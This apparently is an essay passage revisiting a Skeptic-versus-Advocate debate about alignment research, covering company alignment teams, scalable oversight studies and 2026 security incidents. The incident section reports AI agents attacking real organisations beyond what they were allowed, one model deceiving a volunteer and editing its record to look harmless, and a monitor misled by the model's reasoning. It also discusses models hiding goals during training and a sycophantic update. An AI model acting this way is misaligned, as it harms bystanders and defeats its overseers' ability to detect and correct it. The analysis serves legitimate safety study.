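Another commenter asked why alignment researchers need their own team, since bridge builders don't have one team to make the bridge and another to make sure it doesn't fall down. The commenter also asked why the whole company isn't the safety team if alignment work is better in the long run and everyone at OpenAI wants good outcomes. The commenter suggested two possible answers. People might neglect alignment because they get more reward for flashy results, or specialisation might be useful even if everyone had perfect motives.

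Schulman's reason for having a separate alignment team was specialization. In his experience, individuals and teams make progress most easily when they "develop taste and mastery of a narrow range of topics". The Advocate's argument in the post was closer to the case for protecting work with a poor short-term return from commercial pressure. The difference matters for how a company sets up the team. Specialists mainly need time and good colleagues, but a team that exists to resist commercial pressure also needs a budget that product teams can't take away.

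OpenAI's own alignment teams struggled with the second requirement. At the end of 2020, its main alignment group had seven members. Leike took over the team after Christiano left in early 2021. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a much larger effort, the Superalignment team, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

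Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never received close to the computing power it was promised. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research, an approach roughly in line with the bridge comparison. Schulman, who succeeded Leike, did not share the complaint about a lack of support.

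OpenAI created a small Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The team worked more on promoting the company's mission than on technical research, so its closure is weaker evidence than the Superalignment episode. That episode supports the Advocate's view that alignment competes badly with products for resources, but it also suggests that a separate team gives little protection if the company can ignore its promises to that team.

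### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei now runs Anthropic, where the distinction has become part of company policy. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow capabilities progress so that risk prevention can keep up. This assumes that a company can slow capabilities progress without slowing risk prevention just as much.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei noted that the term covers a wide range of activities, from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human involvement. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of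 future frontier models.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the rule on itself. The wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Gangwar reports that it is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

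The waiting period separates alignment research from capabilities research by purpose. Presumably, Anthropic can use a new model for alignment research immediately, as long as the work doesn't enhance future models' capabilities. That condition is hard to apply to work on reward models, for example. A reward model that is harder to fool makes reward hacking less likely, but it also lets developers train the next model more intensively. Somebody has to decide how to classify such a project, and researchers who are eager to use the new model have a reason to call it alignment. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could help check these decisions.

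Even a short wait could have some effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate what would happen if the 14-day rule applied throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The median delay was about two weeks for full automation of AI research and four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. The median for the six-week pretraining delay was only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period with broad exemptions for alignment work would probably delay automation less than these estimates, since some of the exempted research would also improve capabilities.

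## Is alignment work worth doing now, and which kind?

The Skeptic's last argument in *Frequent arguments about alignment* is about timing. Even if alignment needs separate work, most of that work may be premature:

1. Researchers can make useful progress on a problem only when models are powerful enough to show it.
2. One of the biggest problems is how to align superhuman models, which people would struggle to supervise. Nobody had such models in 2021.
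3. Work on that problem would therefore be speculative, and researchers might as well wait.

The Skeptic's last step relies on the unstated assumption that there will be enough time to solve the problem between its first appearance and serious harm. Suppose a solution takes six years of research with suitable models, but companies come to depend on those models after four. Researchers who wait for the models would be two years short. Starting four years before the models arrive would make up the difference, even if the early work were only half as productive. If companies took ten years to depend on the models, researchers could wait and still finish in time.

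The Advocate agrees that progress is faster once researchers can observe a problem, but thinks they can make some progress before then, and that doing nothing is harmful. In the short term, companies will deploy products that optimise simple objectives such as revenue and engagement. Optimising for customers' wellbeing is harder and takes more sophisticated methods. Companies won't bother unless those methods are well known, and regulators can't require methods that don't exist. In the long term, aligning superhuman systems may require major conceptual advances, and AI may become so useful that people feel obliged to let it run companies before those advances arrive. The Advocate adds that the scale of training isn't the bottleneck for alignment research, since researchers can still learn a lot about RLHF from existing models.

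Only this last reply disputes the Skeptic's first step. The short-term reply is a good reason to work on alignment in 2021, but mostly on aligning ordinary products. The Skeptic could accept that and still put off work on superhuman models.

An update to GPT-4o provided a test of the short-term reply in April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated evaluations and small user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the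 update anyway.

Thumbs-up ratings are the kind of easily measured objective that worried the Advocate. However, OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy and could have tested for it. A company needs alignment methods to make responsible products, but it can still fail to use them.

### Practising on existing models

For examples of useful early work, Schulman points to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), published a few months earlier. It proposed working on models that could already outperform some group of people at a particular task. GPT-3, for instance, had been trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies. It could perhaps give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would, but in practice it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model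 could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

She wanted researchers to choose tasks that have no simple automatic score. Go did not qualify, because wins and losses are enough to train a superhuman player. Making a model larger didn't count either, since the aim was to draw out abilities it already had.

Cotra's most concrete suggestion was "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the same judgments as the experts. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, while experienced engineers provide the standard. This is a small version of the problem of supervising superhuman models, except that experts can check the results. Cotra hoped that researchers would then meet serious problems, such as a model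 that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving, while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Cotra partly conceded the Skeptic's first step, saying that existing models might be too weak for the more ambitious projects, such as training models to help the people judging them. The closest finished work was OpenAI's summarisation project. Its model wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the original posters did, but human raters could still judge the results without much help. She advised continuing to improve work of that kind and watching for the chance to go further, perhaps within a couple of years.

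Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected, but he thought GPT-3's medical knowledge pointed to a deeper problem, which was that nobody knew where in the model that knowledge was or how to make the model use it. He was more hopeful about research that looked inside the model than about better ways to shape its behaviour from outside. He also warned against assuming that a method that works in a sandwiching experiment will keep working. It might have worked only because the AI couldn't yet model human psychology in detail, or because the researchers had applied little optimisation.

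Hubinger worried that researchers would spend most of their time on product engineering. Getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice takes a lot of medicine-specific work, so he preferred the more general goal of making it answer honestly. Cotra replied that focusing on honesty could lead researchers to correct mistakes that people easily notice, and so miss cases where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still expected some wasted engineering.

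After publication, another reader questioned the example itself, suggesting that GPT-3 might have no separate store of true medical beliefs, only a mixture of things people write about medicine. Training would then have to supply the truth from outside. These critics disagreed about which early work would carry over to stronger systems, but none of them argued for delay.

### Is simple preference learning enough?

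A commenter on Schulman's post suggested a harder question for the Skeptic. The commenter was confident that preference learning beats prompting, and expected most machine learning researchers to agree once they considered it. But a better-informed Skeptic could accept this and ask why anyone needs more than simple preference learning (fine-tuning on human examples and judgments) plus ad hoc aids for the judges. The Skeptic could ask why researchers should also study how to get at knowledge that people can't check, models that pursue hidden goals, or the internal workings of models.

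The commenter sided with the Advocate but admitted having no reply as short or convincing as those in the post. A full reply would include the claims that more capable models are more dangerous and that alignment might be very hard, supported by stories of how things could fail or by more abstract arguments. Different kinds of research might also need different defences.

Simple preference learning relies on judges who can usually tell which answer is better. Suppose two answers differ only in a subtle error, which makes the faulty one sound more confident. If judges notice the error 30% of the time and otherwise choose the confident answer, the faulty answer wins 70% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those judgments will score it about 0.85 points higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Collecting more judgments from the same people makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct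 it. This is an argument for research on scalable oversight. It is much less relevant to hidden goals, which might not affect any answer the judges see.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tried a simple form of sandwiching. Non-experts answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Researchers had started on Cotra's programme within two years and without superhuman models, which counts against waiting. But the experiment didn't test oversight of a deceptive model.

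Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied that harder case in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different strengths compete in four games that resemble oversight, and measured how performance depended on general ability. They then estimated how often a model could successfully oversee one that was 400 Elo points stronger. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about 91% of the time. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, but only 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in spotting deliberately flawed code and 9.4% in a war game. These figures come from a model fitted to artificial games, so they are poor forecasts for real systems, but they suggest that success depends heavily on the task and that the ad hoc aids in simple preference learning may not be enough.

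Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, answered the commenter's question at greater length in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He accepted that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and that developers could find bad behaviour, confirm it by reading what the model had done, and train it away. He thought developers had mostly met the easy versions of the problem, in which people could still review models' work directly and misalignment usually showed in the models' written reasoning.

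He had listed three possible sources of catastrophe in early 2024:

| Source | Estimated chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prediction alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona that the model learned from text | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
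| Heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks favours agents that seek power and resources | 20–25% | The most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

The last of these is the strongest case against relying on simple preference learning. An agent with its own long-term goals has a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes those goals. Human judges would then approve of its behaviour and find nothing to correct.

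Hubinger also discussed a newer version of the argument for waiting, in which researchers go as far as they can and then hand the hard problems to AI systems that do alignment research. He thought this was a very good plan, but not a reason to put off the hard problems. Developers would have to align these systems first and would need enough experience to judge their results. If companies were racing each other, there might also be too little time to do everything at the end.

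A commenter replied that alignment was proving much easier than expected. They argued that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders do, and that an aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor, which can help with the next. They also thought that models get a well-developed concept of goodness from their original training, and that existing methods draw on it remarkably well. The current level of investment therefore seemed sufficient to them, and they concluded that Anthropic should carry on but "the rest of us should go do something else".

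Hubinger agreed that the chain of models was the main hope, but thought a misaligned model could break it without seizing power itself, by sabotaging safety research and aligning its successor to its own goals. He also thought the gap between one model and the next was growing. Another participant answered that benchmark-based ratings had risen at a roughly steady rate, which suggests a constant gap. Hubinger pointed instead to exponential growth in AI revenue and in the length of tasks that models can do. The chain depends on whether one model can reliably check the next one's work, which neither kind of measure can establish.

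### Two senses of "misaligned"

The preference-learning challenge assumes that everyone means the same thing by alignment. Another commenter doubted this, in the form of a further dialogue between the Skeptic and the Advocate:

- **Skeptic:** People use "misaligned" in two senses. In sense 1, an AI has such general, large-scale goals that it comes to want to kill everyone, or something equally bad. In sense 2, it doesn't quite do what people want. The early warnings were about sense 1, but the examples people now give are of sense 2. Are the faults of current models evidence of future catastrophe, or only of further faults?
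- **Advocate:** Agency comes in degrees. GPT-3 has a little of it, and in so far as it is trying to do anything, it is trying to do the wrong thing, because its training rewarded the wrong thing. More agentic systems trained in the same way will pursue the wrong thing in a much more worrying way.
- **Skeptic:** That is possible, but language models are actually evidence against sense 1. They seem quite intelligent without being very agentic, whereas the original arguments held that intelligence and agency go closely together.
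- **Advocate:** Even if that undermines the original arguments, it doesn't undermine the more recent ones.
- **Skeptic:** The recent arguments rely on speculative assumptions about economic competition and failures of coordination, and few people have examined them carefully.
- **Advocate:** Those assumptions seem like common sense, since many people already worry about the excesses of capitalism. Even if they are speculative, the risk deserves a lot of effort.

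The commenter was sympathetic to both speakers and said the exchange was roughly a debate with themselves. Another commenter, TAG, saw the same problem with "friendliness", an older term for alignment, because an unfriendly AI sometimes means that everyone dies and sometimes only that people don't get utopia.

The Skeptic is right that GPT-3's faults are weak evidence that catastrophe is coming, because almost everybody would have expected a new technology to have faults. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and thinks such faults were 99% likely if catastrophe is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Observing the faults should raise the estimate only to about 20.7%. In the first reply, the Advocate tries to strengthen this evidence by pointing to a cause shared by the faults and the danger, but the size of the danger then depends on how agentic future systems become, which we can't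 learn from GPT-3's mistakes.

Later experience supports the Skeptic's claim about models trained only to predict text, and is why Hubinger lowered the first of his three estimates. GPT-3 did have a gap between intelligence and agency, but companies have since trained language models to work as agents because customers will pay for systems that carry out long tasks. This gives some support to the Advocate's appeal to economic competition.

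### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Incidents in the summer of 2026 made the two senses harder to apply. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. They worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

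Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but usually continued when researchers reran parts of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

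Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, which rules out the large-scale goals of sense 1, at least on the available evidence. But "not quite doing what people want" understates breaking into a stranger's database. The commenter's sense 1 combines a kind of motivation with a scale of harm, and these cases show that the two don't always occur together, since a model with a narrow goal can do serious damage if it pursues that goal without regard for anyone else.

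A separate case makes the lack of concealment less reassuring. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a security exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

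Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but deception was useful for the task. The arguments about sense 1 rely on the same step from a goal to harmful means. These incidents are therefore better evidence about catastrophe than GPT-3's mistakes were, even though the goal was small. But there were only a few of them, and they happened under unusual conditions, with some of the models' normal safeguards turned off.

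Mythos 5 may have believed that the people were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this in simulated versions of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. A sincere mistake about whether the people were real is therefore at most part of the explanation.

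The model's account of its surroundings also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Ordinary oversight failed in this case even though the model was doing nothing too complex for people to understand.

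Newer models did better. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Part of the improvement may come from training tasks that teach a model to respect limits. For example, a task can give the model an impossible assignment and reward it for admitting failure. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and it made one version of the model with them and one without. It had little evidence that the tasks helped and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable.

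Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such tasks had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model. The episode supports the Advocate's case for developing methods before companies urgently need them. The tasks already existed, but Anthropic had not yet done the experiments that would have justified keeping them even though they seemed to make the product somewhat worse.
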